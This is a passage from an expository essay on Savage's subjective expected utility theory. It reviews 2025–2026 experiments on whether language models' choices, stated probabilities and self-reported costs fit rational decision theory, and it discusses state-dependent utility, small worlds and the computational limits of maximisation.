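*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on four axioms that together imply expected utility when probabilities are given. The models included versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, all of them open-weight. In most questions a model could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

| Axiom | What the researchers asked | What counted as a violation |
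| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | the same choice with the options in both orders | an answer that changed with the order, or one such as "incomparable" |
| Transitivity | all three pairings of three options | a cycle |
| Continuity | $20 for certain or a gamble on $30 and $10, with the chance of $30 rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points | switching back and forth between the gamble and the certain sum |
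| Independence | two options, and then the same two options each mixed with a third | a reversed preference |

A model's score was the proportion of cases that satisfied the axioms. Models scored consistently higher across families and sizes when they reasoned before answering. Tak and colleagues considered models that answered without reasoning so unreliable that they did not try to estimate utilities for them. Emotional prompts, such as an instruction to pretend to be afraid, modestly lowered the scores of a Qwen3 model.

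The independence test uses lotteries whose probabilities the prompt states, so it does not directly test P2, which applies to events whatever the agent thinks of their chances. In Savage's theory, independence for lotteries follows from P2 and the other axioms. Independence does not imply P2, though, because a maxmin agent satisfies independence when the odds are known but violates P2 when they are unknown.

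The test would also miss many agents that make the usual Allais choices. The prompt told the models to maximise their monetary gain, so the test measured whether they could follow that goal consistently, not whether they had consistent preferences of their own. In one published example, a model chose between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, each with $10 otherwise. The first option pays at least as much whatever happens. Buchak's cautious agent would choose it, as would almost anyone who wants more money, so a violation here would reveal confusion rather than a special regard for certainty.

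One sample transcript shows how hard such answers can be to interpret. Asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B wrote at length about whether an AI can receive money and what answer the user expected. It concluded that it should respond "Indifferent", but then answered "B", the $30.

In another experiment, Tak and colleagues offered a choice between two urns. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Drawing a red ball from the chosen urn won a prize, such as $30. The researchers varied the prize and randomized the order of the urns. Most models chose the urn with the known mix almost every time, far more often than people typically do. The researchers describe the ambiguity aversion of Qwen3-4B with reasoning as near-complete. The instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3 mostly chose based on the order of the options, which made it seem neutral.

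When the odds were stated, Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched from a certain sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected payoff became larger. Expected-value choices with known odds and avoidance of unknown odds are what the maxmin theory predicts. But the experiment does not show that the model violates P2, for two reasons:

- The prize always depended on a red ball. A model that believed the unknown urn was less than half red, perhaps because it suspected a trick, would choose the known urn and still maximise expected utility. If it also chose the known urn when black won, it would have to think both colours less than 50% likely, which is impossible.
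- A model that gave red a probability of exactly 1/2 in both urns would be indifferent, and it could break every tie in favour of the known urn. A high rate of choosing that urn shows that the pattern is regular, but not that the model would give up anything to avoid the unknown one.

Evidence from other models is less direct. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models from 2023 and 2024 sixteen questions from psychology, 100 times each. Six questions were about preferences, including an Ellsberg problem with two urns, and ten were about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like, irrational answers to five of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Opus to four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to three each. These totals combine the Ellsberg problem with questions about gains, losses and other matters, so they do not measure ambiguity aversion on its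 own.

Within each family, larger and newer models tended to be more human-like on the preference questions but more rational on the belief questions. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback contributed to the first trend. If so, some violations would come from the choices that people reward, and better calculation would not remove them. Telling the models to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility made their answers modestly more rational.

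Later models that reason before answering show a different pattern. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared the risky choices of 20 models with those of people and of an imaginary agent that maximises its expected payoff. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, among them GPT-5.1, tended towards rational choices. The order of the options and the framing of results as gains or losses had little effect on them, and they behaved similarly whether they were given the odds or a history of past results. Conversational models were much less rational, and all of these details affected their choices. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key cause of the difference.

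Giving a model a history of results is closer to Savage's setting than giving it a probability, because the model has to form its own estimate. But a long history supplies the evidence that is missing from Ellsberg's urn. A model could handle such histories perfectly and still avoid bets it knows nothing about.

An experiment can use an urn without testing for ambiguity aversion. Helzner gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gambles like Ellsberg's, along with decisions about insurance claims, and estimated how closely their choices followed expected utility. His statistical model assumes that an agent has one probability function and makes random errors, with fewer errors when more utility is at stake. A systematic dislike of unknown odds can therefore appear only as error or as a distorted belief, so Helzner presents the study as an illustration of his method and not as a test of ambiguity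 aversion.

None of these models is among the strongest of December 2026. A sharper test for newer models would use both pairs of bets on Ellsberg's urn and pay slightly more for the bets with unknown odds. The experimenter would offer $90 on red or $91 on black, and then $90 on "black or yellow" or $91 on "red or yellow". If a model chose the $90 bet in both cases, whatever the order and wording, indifference could not explain its choices, because an indifferent agent would take the extra dollar. Nor could suspicion about the number of black balls, because no single probability of drawing black fits both choices. The remaining possibilities would be a violation of P2 and a preferential gap that the model resolves by choosing the known odds. Raising the $91 further would help to distinguish them, because only an agent with a gap would have a range of payoffs at which it prefers neither bet.

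## Separating what an agent believes from what it values

P2 lets an observer consider each state on its own, but it does not separate the agent's beliefs from its values. If the coding agent would rather win an hour of computing time when its sixth change has a bug than when it has none, it may think a bug is more likely than not, or the hour may be more useful to it when there is a bug to fix.

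In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, Karni (2008) uses a theorem of Peter Wakker's to show that an agent satisfying conditions like P1 and P2 chooses as if it gave each consequence a score in each state and added up the scores. The result assumes that at least three states matter and that preferences are continuous. In Savage's theory, the score of a consequence *x* in a state *s* is *P*(*s*) × *u*(*x*). Splitting the score into these two factors requires P3, P4 and constant acts.

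### How P3 and P4 split the score

The following scores are invented. They measure how much better each prize is than nothing.

| Prize | Score if there is a bug | Score if there is no bug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| an hour of computing, equally useful either way | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| an hour of computing, more useful if there is a bug | 1.2 | 0.6 |

In the top two rows, the scores are in the ratio 2 to 3, which gives a probability of 0.4 for a bug and 0.6 for no bug. Within each column, the hour scores twice as much as the money, so it has twice the utility. An agent with the scores in the bottom row would bet on a bug to win computing time but on no bug to win money. P4 rules this out, because it requires the agent to favour the same event whatever the prize. Applied to many events, including combinations with coin tosses, P4 makes the ratio between the columns the same for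 every prize.

P3 is weaker, since it requires only that the agent rank consequences in the same order in every state. Even the bottom row satisfies it, because an hour of computing is better than nothing with or without a bug. In an apparent counterexample that Savage discussed, someone must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before learning whether a picnic will be near water. Savage replied that consequences in his sense are experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends or sitting on the beach with a new racket while the friends swim. Owning a racket is therefore not a consequence. A person can rank these experiences in the same order wherever the picnic takes place.

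A similar reply works for the computing time. "An hour of computing with a bug to fix" and "an hour of computing with nothing to fix" are different consequences, and each can have a single value. This removes the conflict with P4, but a constant act must yield the same consequence in every state, so one such act would have to yield "an hour of computing with a bug to fix" even in states where there is no bug.

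### Different beliefs behind the same choices

An agent can satisfy P4 even if a state multiplies the value of every prize by the same factor. For example, everything might matter twice as much to Agent 2 if there is a bug.

| | *P*(bug) | *P*(no bug) | Utility of *x* if there is a bug | Utility of *x* if there is no bug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | *u*(*x*) | *u*(*x*) |
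| Agent 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2*u*(*x*) | *u*(*x*) |

Consider an act that yields *x* if there is a bug and *y* otherwise. Its expected utility is

- for Agent 1: 1/2 × *u*(*x*) + 1/2 × *u*(*y*)
- for Agent 2: 1/3 × 2*u*(*x*) + 2/3 × *u*(*y*) = 2/3 × *u*(*x*) + 2/3 × *u*(*y*)

Agent 2's figure is always 4/3 of Agent 1's, so the two agents rank all acts in the same order. If one satisfies Savage's axioms, so does the other. Savage's theorem assigns both agents a probability of 1/2 that there is a bug, but Agent 2 believes the probability is different.

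Karni gives a general way to construct such pairs. He chooses a positive number γ(*s*) for each state, within some fixed bound. He then multiplies each state's probability by γ(*s*), rescales the results to sum to 1, and divides the utilities in that state by γ(*s*). Because γ(*s*) cancels in every expected utility, infinitely many probability functions fit the same preferences. Savage's is unique only if each consequence must have the same utility in every state. No choice among Savage's acts could refute this restriction, and Karni's earlier paper, *Probabilities and Beliefs* (1996), calls it a tacit convention that the axioms do not imply.

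Requiring state-independent utility does not always settle an agent's probabilities either, because it may be unclear which acts are constant. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) shows this with an example about two currencies. Suppose that tomorrow a dollar will buy either 200 yen or 100 yen, and that an agent is indifferent between winning $1 if the dollar is strong and winning $1 if it is weak. An observer who assumes that a dollar has a constant value will infer that the agent thinks the two exchange rates equally likely. But the agent must also be indifferent between winning 200 yen if the dollar is strong and winning 100 yen if it is weak, since each sum would be worth a dollar. An observer who assumes that a yen has a constant value will therefore infer a probability of 1/3 for a strong dollar and 2/3 for a weak one. If the sums are small enough for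 utility to be proportional to money, both descriptions fit all the agent's choices and satisfy P3 and P4.

*On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000) likewise argues that the standard method can yield the wrong probabilities even when preferences are state-independent.

Someone who regards a probability as nothing more than a summary of choices may not mind. But Agents 1 and 2 can behave differently in situations that Savage's acts do not cover. Ordinary evidence will not make their choices differ. If a warning message is three times as likely when there is a bug, Bayes's rule raises Agent 1's probability of a bug to 3/4 and Agent 2's to 3/5. With Agent 2's doubled utilities included, both agents give three times as much weight to what happens if there is a bug as to what happens if there is not. But if a source they both trust tells them that the chance of a bug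 is exactly 1/2, Agent 1 will act as before, since that is already its probability, while Agent 2 will raise its probability and start to behave differently.

The agents would also differ if they could influence whether there is a bug. If the prize is the same either way, Agent 1 gains nothing from a bug, but Agent 2 would want one because it would then value the prize twice as much. Karni describes a similar problem in insurance. An insurer who misjudges a customer's beliefs and values may later offer a revised policy that the customer accepts but that no longer gives them a reason to take the precautions the insurer expects.

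### Constant acts and the cancelled flight

Savage compares consequences by comparing constant acts, so he needs a constant act for every consequence, though he never stated this as an axiom. Gaifman and Liu illustrate the difficulty with a traveller who can reach a nearby city by plane or train and chooses the plane, but the flight is cancelled. If the flight had left as usual, the consequence would have been "arrived by plane" at a certain time. Savage's theory requires an act that yields this consequence in every state, including one in which no plane flies.

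The omelette example has the same problem, since a constant act would have to make a good six-egg omelette from five good eggs and a rotten one. So do the coin-toss bets used to measure the coding agent's utilities, because some of them had to deliver a working program with all six changes even if the sixth had a bug. Gaifman and Liu accept that a cook can imagine a miraculous omelette, but they think it is too much to ask even an idealised agent to take the miracle seriously enough to rank it alongside real possibilities. *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) makes a similar point about decisions that risk death or serious injury, since a person cannot enjoy a prize in good health in a state where they have died.

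Describing consequences in less detail would avoid the impossible constant acts that full descriptions create. "Arrived by noon" could happen whether or not the plane flies. But the value of such a brief consequence may depend on the state, whereas a full description keeps the value fixed. A traveller who finds the flight cancelled, for example, might arrive by noon but exhausted after a long drive.

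Gaifman and Liu proved that Savage's method needs only two constant acts, as long as the agent prefers one to the other. For the traveller, let these be staying at home, with a utility of 0, and staying at home with a gift of $500, with a utility of 1. Both are possible whatever happens to the flight. With invented numbers, the method works like this:

1. Offer bets that pay the gift on various events, with staying at home otherwise. As in Savage's proof, these determine the agent's probabilities. Suppose the probability that the flight leaves is 0.9.
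2. Take the act that yields "arrived by plane" if the flight leaves and "stayed at home" if it does not.
3. Compare this act with bets that pay the gift on only part of the event that the flight leaves. Suppose the agent is indifferent when that part has a probability of 0.72.
4. Divide 0.72 by 0.9. The utility of arriving by plane is 0.8.

Each consequence now appears only in states where some available act could produce it, so the agent never has to imagine arriving by plane when no plane flies. It still needs preferences over many acts that nobody could arrange.

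However, the result covers only acts with finitely many consequences, and only consequences that some act yields with positive probability. Gaifman and Liu suggest that a modified P7 might extend it, but they do not think a theory of decision needs this, because real decisions involve finitely many options and consequences. For most purposes, the result seems worth these restrictions. Dropping P7 also removes the argument that utility must be bounded, which relied on it.

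But each of the two constant acts must still have the same value in every state, and the agent's choices may not show whether it does. If there are only two constant acts, P4 has no second pair of prizes to compare with the first. Suppose the gift is worth twice as much to the traveller on a day when the flight is cancelled. The probability that the flight leaves, as inferred from the traveller's bets, will then be about 0.82, although the traveller believes it is 0.9.

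### Acts that change the probabilities

Savage's states must not depend on what the agent chooses. When they do, as with the student deciding whether to study, the observer can redefine each state to specify what would happen under every option, but the number of states then grows quickly. With two possible results for each option, three options give 2³ = 8 states and ten give 1,024. Most of the differences between these states would never be observed, because nobody sees the results of the options the agent did not take.

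The philosopher Richard Jeffrey took another approach in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, the agent ranks propositions, including propositions about its own actions. The desirability of a proposition *A* is an average over the ways in which it could be true:

Des(*A*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *A*) × Des(*A* and *s*).

Here *P*(*s* | *A*) is the probability of *s* given that *A* is true, so it can differ from one action to another. For example, a student's probability of passing can be higher if they study than if they don't. The theory also needs no constant acts, so the agent does not have to rank impossible propositions such as "I arrive by plane and no plane flies."

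Gaifman and Liu agree that Jeffrey avoids the problem of constant acts but say his theory has serious problems of its own. A common objection is that the formula does not distinguish causation from correlation. If the coding agent usually runs tests when it has written bad code, running tests is a sign of a bug, so it may look undesirable even though tests do not cause bugs.

Jeffrey's theory also leaves the probabilities less certain. Suppose a project will either succeed or fail, and consider two ways of describing an agent:

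| | *P*(success) | Des(success) | *P*(failure) | Des(failure) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description A | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Description B | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/4 | −2 |

The average desirability is 0 in both descriptions. We get Description B from Description A by multiplying each proposition's probability by 1 + Des/2, where Des is its desirability in A, and dividing Des by the same amount. If all the desirabilities in A lie between −1 and 1, this conversion works for every other proposition too and leaves the ranking unchanged. An observer therefore cannot tell from an agent's preferences whether it gives success a probability of 1/2 or 3/4. In Jeffrey's theory, preferences fix a single probability function only if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, whereas Savage's axioms require utility to have both. If desirability has either limit, the observer needs further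 information, such as the agent's direct judgements of which propositions are more likely.

Karni instead keeps unique probabilities by considering a wider range of choices. In his theory, an agent makes plans that specify an action and a bet for each observation it might receive. For example, a person might plan to change their diet and buy insurance if a blood test shows high cholesterol. The diet affects the chance of a heart attack, and the insurance is a bet on whether one occurs.

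Some bets in this theory compensate exactly for good or bad results, so the person holding one does not mind which result occurs. Karni calls them constant-utility bets. Someone with such a bet on a heart attack would care only about the effort of dieting, so news about the risk of a heart attack would not change how they compared dieting with not dieting. An observer can therefore identify these bets from choices, without assuming that a sum of money is worth the same in sickness and in health, and can use them to recover a unique set of probabilities for each action.

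### Comparing a model's stated beliefs with its decisions

An experimenter can easily compare what a language model states with what it does by asking for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, and repeating both as often as necessary. A model's elicited belief is the probability it states when asked.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in four medical settings. Two used real patient data, on structural heart disease and on diabetes. The other two used statistical models of fever and crying in children, built by an expert in paediatrics. The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all from 2025, using 200 cases and five repetitions for each setting. The model gave the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation with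 the same evidence, it could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

They asked whether the choices could come from a nearly rational agent that believed the stated probabilities and chose better options more often than worse ones. They did not assume that they knew the models' utilities, or that the models always chose the best option. The value of an action could depend on whether the patient had the condition, but not on the rest of the evidence. Without this limit, any behaviour would fit, because an agent could value whatever action it took in each case.

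Their framework leads to two tests. The sufficiency test checks whether a model's decision reveals anything about the patient beyond the probability it stated. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a condition, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses 40 of the patients, of whom 18 have the condition, and rules it out for the other 60, of whom 12 have it. Its decisions distinguish a group with a 45% rate from a group with a 20% rate, although it stated the same probability for everyone.

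The monotonicity test checks whether, as the stated probability of the condition rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are relatively more valuable when the patient has it. When there were three actions, Yamin and colleagues searched for any set of relative values that would make the choices fit this pattern.

All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the sufficiency test. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers predicted which patients had the condition, first from the stated probability alone and then from both the probability and the decision. Averaged over the four settings, adding the decision reduced the squared error by about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The failures were therefore small on average for the strongest models, but they were larger for heart disease,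 where the reduction was 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek R1.

If a model rounds its probabilities to the nearest 10%, or states a slightly different number each time, its decisions can contain information that the stated number leaves out. A failure therefore does not mean that the model is hiding information.

The results for monotonicity were better. Nine combinations clearly passed, and six were compatible with choices that never moved in the wrong direction. Only Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly failed.

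Yamin and colleagues also compared each model's answers to the usual question with its answers when they told it that it would be scored on the accuracy of its probability. This loosely resembles a test of P4, since a belief should not depend on what is at stake. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the answers differed about as much as when the researchers repeated the usual question. For Llama 4 Scout, they differed considerably more.

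The stated probabilities were not very consistent with each other, though. If a fifth of patients have a certain symptom, and the chance of illness is 50% with it and 10% without it, the overall chance must be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. All the models typically violated this rule by much more than a statistical baseline did. Savage's axioms guarantee that the probabilities behind an agent's choices are consistent, but the probabilities a model states can be inconsistent even if they predict its decisions.

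A model could pass both tests even if the probabilities it states are not the ones it acts on. For example, it could pass while always stating the square of the probability it acts on, such as 25% when it acts on 50%, because squaring keeps the patients in the same order and loses no information. An observer who took its statements literally would attribute its willingness to diagnose at 25% to a strong dislike of missing an illness. As with Agents 1 and 2, a mistake about probability can look like a difference in values.

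### Recovering a model's costs

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) took the stated probabilities as beliefs and used the choices to infer values. It covered the same settings and models. The researchers estimated three costs: *c*FP for diagnosing a condition that is absent, *c*FN for missing one that is present, and *c*D for deferring. If *p* is the stated probability of the condition, the expected costs are:

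- diagnose: (1 − *p*) × *c*FP
- rule out: *p* × *c*FN
- defer: *c*D

Researchers assumed that a model chooses actions with lower expected losses more often, and found the losses that best explained its choices. Only the ratios between the losses matter. For example, a model that switches from ruling out an illness to diagnosing it when its stated probability reaches 0.2 treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. But if it acts on a probability of 0.4 when it states 0.2, the true ratio is only 1.5.

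Yamin and colleagues checked how errors in the stated probabilities would affect the results. Random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5%. But the ratios could still be distorted if a model consistently overstated or understated its probabilities.

The table shows how often each model took the action with the lowest expected cost, under the costs it reported when asked and under the costs the researchers estimated from its choices. For the last column, the researchers added the probability the model had stated earlier to the decision prompt and estimated the costs again.

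| Model | Reported costs | Recovered costs | Recovered costs, stated probability in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models described their own values poorly, since the costs they reported fitted their decisions much less closely than the recovered costs did. But this comparison favours the recovered costs, because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. In some settings the models almost always deferred, which a deferral cost near zero can explain, but this reveals little about how a model weighs the two kinds of error.

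The models also deferred less when the prompt included the probability they had stated, as if deferring had become a worse option. Including it should have made no difference if they were already acting on that probability. Either they had been acting on something else, or seeing an explicit number changed how they weighed the options.

A further experiment tried to change beliefs and values separately. When the researchers told a model which costs to use, its implied costs usually moved in the right direction, but they often fell short of the target or overshot it, and sometimes moved the wrong way. The improvement in the model's decisions correlated at 0.56 with the improvement predicted from changing the costs alone, and at 0.91 when the prediction used the costs the model actually adopted. Its decisions therefore changed much as expected from a shift in values.

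Telling a model the correct probabilities had less predictable effects. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26 when only the beliefs in the fitted description were changed, and 0.75 when the costs were changed too. If an agent's beliefs and values are separate, new information about a patient's risk should not change the cost it assigns to a missed illness. These models did not behave that way, even though a single set of costs explained most of their choices under any one prompt.

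### Decisions about a model's own abilities

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found a closer match between models' stated probabilities and their choices in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They offered models a series of nine contracts to write Python functions. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. They ran 512 such series with Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not let the models reason before answering, because the models might then have solved the problem first.

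Each contract gave the model an even chance of receiving a task that it could solve. All the models were overconfident and remained so after repeated failures, but their decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success. For each level of accumulated profit, the researchers found the stated chance that best separated accepted contracts from refused ones. Nearly all the models' decisions fit these thresholds.

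The researchers used the thresholds to calculate utilities. At the threshold, accepting and declining are equally good, so if *p* is the threshold at a profit of *w*,

*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

If a model with no profit accepts a bet when its chance of winning is 70% or higher, and we set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1, then *u*(−1) is about −2.33. For this model, losing a dollar is more than twice as bad as gaining one is good. Barkan and colleagues found that every model was risk-averse in this way, and that every utility function increased with profit, as rationality requires. But the equation produces a utility function that increases with profit for any thresholds between 0% and 100%, so the evidence of rationality is that the models kept to their thresholds.

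This consistency is easier to achieve than in the medical experiments, because the models wrote the probability and then the decision in the same reply. The medical models also became much more consistent when the prompt contained a probability. These results suggest that the models can base a decision on a probability already in the conversation, but that the probability they state in one conversation only partly explains what they decide in another. A stated probability is therefore better evidence about a decision made alongside it than about a model's behaviour in general.

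Even in the contract experiment, beliefs and values were hard to separate. After a few contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much less willing to accept new ones, although its stated chance of success fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues interpreted this as strong risk aversion. But the model may have learned to discount its own estimates and acted on a lower chance than it stated. The prompt had also told it to decline any contract it was not confident of completing. Offering it bets with the same stakes on a coin with known odds would help separate these explanations, because a risk-averse model would turn down many of those bets as well.

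## Infinitely many preferences and tests on finitely many choices

An experimenter can ask an agent only finitely many questions, but Savage's axioms concern infinitely many preferences, nearly all of which the agent will never act on. A finite test can show that an agent violates some of the axioms, but it cannot show that the agent satisfies all of them, only that the observed choices are consistent with doing so.

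### The size of Savage's demand

P6 requires ever less likely events, so there must be infinitely many states, which an unlimited series of coin tosses can supply. An agent can have opinions about all of them by following a simple rule, such as treating all sequences of the same length as equally likely.

The acts are more demanding, because P1 requires the agent to rank every function from states to consequences. The coding agent's original decision has two states and five consequences, which allow 5² = 25 acts. Adding ten coin tosses gives 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 states and 5²⁰⁴⁸ acts, a number with 1,432 digits. No agent could store a ranking of that many acts as a list, but an agent could generate the ranking from a rule. With a probability for each event and a utility for each of the five consequences, it could calculate the expected utility of any act. So the number of preferences alone does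 not prevent a machine from satisfying the axioms.

A harder requirement to meet is that the agent miss no logical consequence of what it knows. Two descriptions of the same function describe the same act, so the agent must treat them alike, even if it is hard to tell that they match. Camara's *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021) gives the example of an investor considering a share in a group of trucking and shipping companies. Instead of stating the chance of a profit, the group tells the investor that profits will be high if some route of a certain length visits all the required places. The map determines whether such a route exists, but finding out may take far longer than the investor has.

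The coding agent has the same problem. It can read the sixth change, and for many bugs the program's text determines whether the bug is there. An agent that saw every logical consequence of what it read would already know whether such a bug was there, and would have no reason to test for it. An observer who attributes to the coding agent a probability of 0.647 that there is no bug has therefore departed from Savage's ideal.

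Finite tests also cannot refute P6. The axiom requires some division of the states to be fine enough, but doesn't limit how fine it can be. If changing an act's outcome on one of 16 coin sequences alters an agent's preference, changing it on one of 4,096 might not. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) argues more generally that continuity axioms have no content for a finite collection of options.

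### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage used the term "grand world" for the most detailed description of everything relevant to a person. A small world omits some of that detail, so each of its states is an event in the grand world that covers many detailed possibilities. Each of its consequences is a grand-world act, because its value still depends on the omitted facts. In one of Savage's examples, a man named Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. How much he would enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets the long holiday in a warm region that he hopes for, so an outcome that looks certain still has an uncertain value.

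Leaving facts out can change the probabilities that an observer infers. Suppose the coding agent can win an hour of computing time, which is worthless if the server is down, and has the following beliefs:

| Grand-world event | Probability | Value of the hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bug, server works | 0.2 | 1 |
| bug, server down | 0.3 | 0 |
| no bug, server works | 0.4 | 1 |
| no bug, server down | 0.1 | 0 |

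An observer who ignores the server sees a small world with two states, "bug" and "no bug". A bet of one hour has an expected value of 0.2 on a bug and 0.4 on no bug, so the observer infers that the probability of a bug is 1/3. If the value of computing time is proportional to its length, bets of two hours or ten minutes lead to the same probability, so nothing in the small world conflicts with the axioms. If the observer then adds the server to the description and uses a prize that keeps its value when the server is down, the inferred probability of a bug becomes 0.2 + 0.3 = 1/2, although the agent has learned nothing.

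Savage knew about this problem. He called a small world that satisfies his axioms a pseudo-microcosm, and he called a pseudo-microcosm a real microcosm only if its probabilities agree with those of the grand world. He thought it unlikely that anyone would be misled in practice, but he admitted he could not give a usable test for whether a pseudo-microcosm is a real microcosm. Gaifman and Liu's reduction to two constant acts does not solve the problem either.

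Every prompt describes a small world, and a model may fill in the missing facts differently in different states. For example, it may assume that a company in trouble will not pay its debts. An experimenter can check for this by offering several unrelated prizes. In the example, money and computing time would have given different probabilities, which would have violated P4 and shown that the small world was too coarse. If many prizes give the same probability, that is some evidence that a finer description would give it too, but a further detail could still change it.

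### What limited computation rules out

Camara asked what expected-utility maximisation requires of an agent that must decide in a reasonable time. The agents in the model choose between lotteries with known probabilities, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. When a menu combines many decisions, the number of possible plans grows much faster than the description of the menu. Ten decisions with two options each allow 1,024 plans, and 300 such decisions allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

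The main result uses three properties:

- Rational: the agent's choices maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function.
- Tractable: some algorithm can make the choices in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the menu's description.
- Symmetric: it makes no difference which decision produced which result, as when an investor does not care which asset a dollar came from.

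Camara proved that if P ≠ NP, choices with all three properties reveal a utility function that is a sum of separate parts:

*u*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) = *u*₁(*x*₁) + *u*₂(*x*₂) + …

P ≠ NP is the conjecture that for some problems, an algorithm can quickly check a proposed solution, but no algorithm can quickly find one. An agent whose utility is a sum of separate parts, one for each decision, can take each decision on its own, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. This form of utility is very restrictive. For example, an investor who cares only about total income must be risk-neutral, because a function of a sum splits into separate parts only if it is linear.

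To see why other utility functions are hard to maximise, suppose the coding agent must choose version A or version B for each component of a program. One of many equally likely requests will then arrive. The program can serve a request if at least one of that request's two conditions holds, such as "component 3 is version A" or "component 7 is version B". To maximise the chance of serving the request that arrives, the agent must choose versions that would serve as many of the possible requests as it can. This problem is called MAX 2-SAT, and no algorithm solves it in a reasonable time for all large cases unless P = NP. It is hard because the best version of one component depends on the versions chosen for others. For example, if component 3 already serves a request, component 7 can be set to serve a different one. Camara showed that, for every symmetric utility function that is not a sum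 of separate parts, someone can encode a problem of this kind in a menu.

An agent may therefore do better by its own standards if it violates the axioms. Camara proved this with a construction that, for 98 decisions, has 100 equally likely states. In each decision the agent takes either a shared ticket, which pays $1 in states 99 and 100, or a separate ticket, which pays $1 in a single state where no other ticket pays. The agent wants to maximise the expected square root of its total winnings.

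1. An agent that takes each decision on its own prefers the shared ticket every time, because a 2% chance of $1 is better than a 1% chance. It wins $98 in two states and nothing in the other 98, which is worth 0.02 × √98 ≈ 0.20.
2. A greedy agent takes the decisions in order, considering its earlier choices but ignoring later ones. It also starts with a shared ticket. A second shared ticket would add only 0.02 × (√2 − 1) ≈ 0.008, while a separate ticket adds 0.01, so it takes separate tickets from then on. It wins $1 in 99 of the 100 states, which is worth 0.99.

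With 9,998 decisions and 10,000 states, the first agent gets about 0.02 and the greedy agent gets almost 1. For objectives like this one, where extra money matters less the more the agent already has, the greedy method always achieves at least half of the best possible value. But it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones, which violates the continuity axiom for lotteries. Camara calls this a trilemma because, for many objectives, choices can be any two of rational, tractable and approximately optimal, but not all three.

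For symmetric choices, the trilemma follows from the first theorem and the ticket example, so it depends only on P ≠ NP. That conjecture was still unproven when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in it at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Camara also proved a more general theorem for choices that are not symmetric, which allows a limited number of decisions to interact. It assumes a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. But Aaronson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Camara's version is a stronger claim, so it is refuted too. The general theorem therefore needs a different assumption, as does the general form of the trilemma, because its proof uses that theorem.

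These results do not show that a limited agent must violate Savage's axioms. The axioms concern choices between two acts, and an agent can easily compare two clearly described options even if its utility is not a sum of separate parts. It could rank any two plans consistently and still be unable to find the best of 2 × 10⁹⁰. The difficulty also arises only across infinitely many menus, since an algorithm can memorise the best choice from each menu in any finite set, and an agent may rarely meet the hardest cases.

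The results challenge the assumption that more capable agents will look more and more like expected-utility maximisers in everything they do. Faster hardware does not remove the computational obstacle, because if an agent searches through every plan, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more two-way decisions in the same time. An agent that has to make many connected decisions may do better with a good shortcut, even if no single utility function fits the resulting choices.

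### A condition for finitely many purchases

To test for SEU, an experimenter needs a condition that finitely many choices can satisfy or violate. Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, found one for an agent that divides a budget between claims on different states. A claim on a state pays $1 if that state is true and nothing otherwise. Suppose there are two states and the agent makes two purchases:

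| | Price, state 1 | Price, state 2 | Claims bought, state 1 | Claims bought, state 2 | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First purchase | $2 | $1 | 3 | 2 | $8 |
| Second purchase | $1 | $2 | 4 | 5 | $14 |

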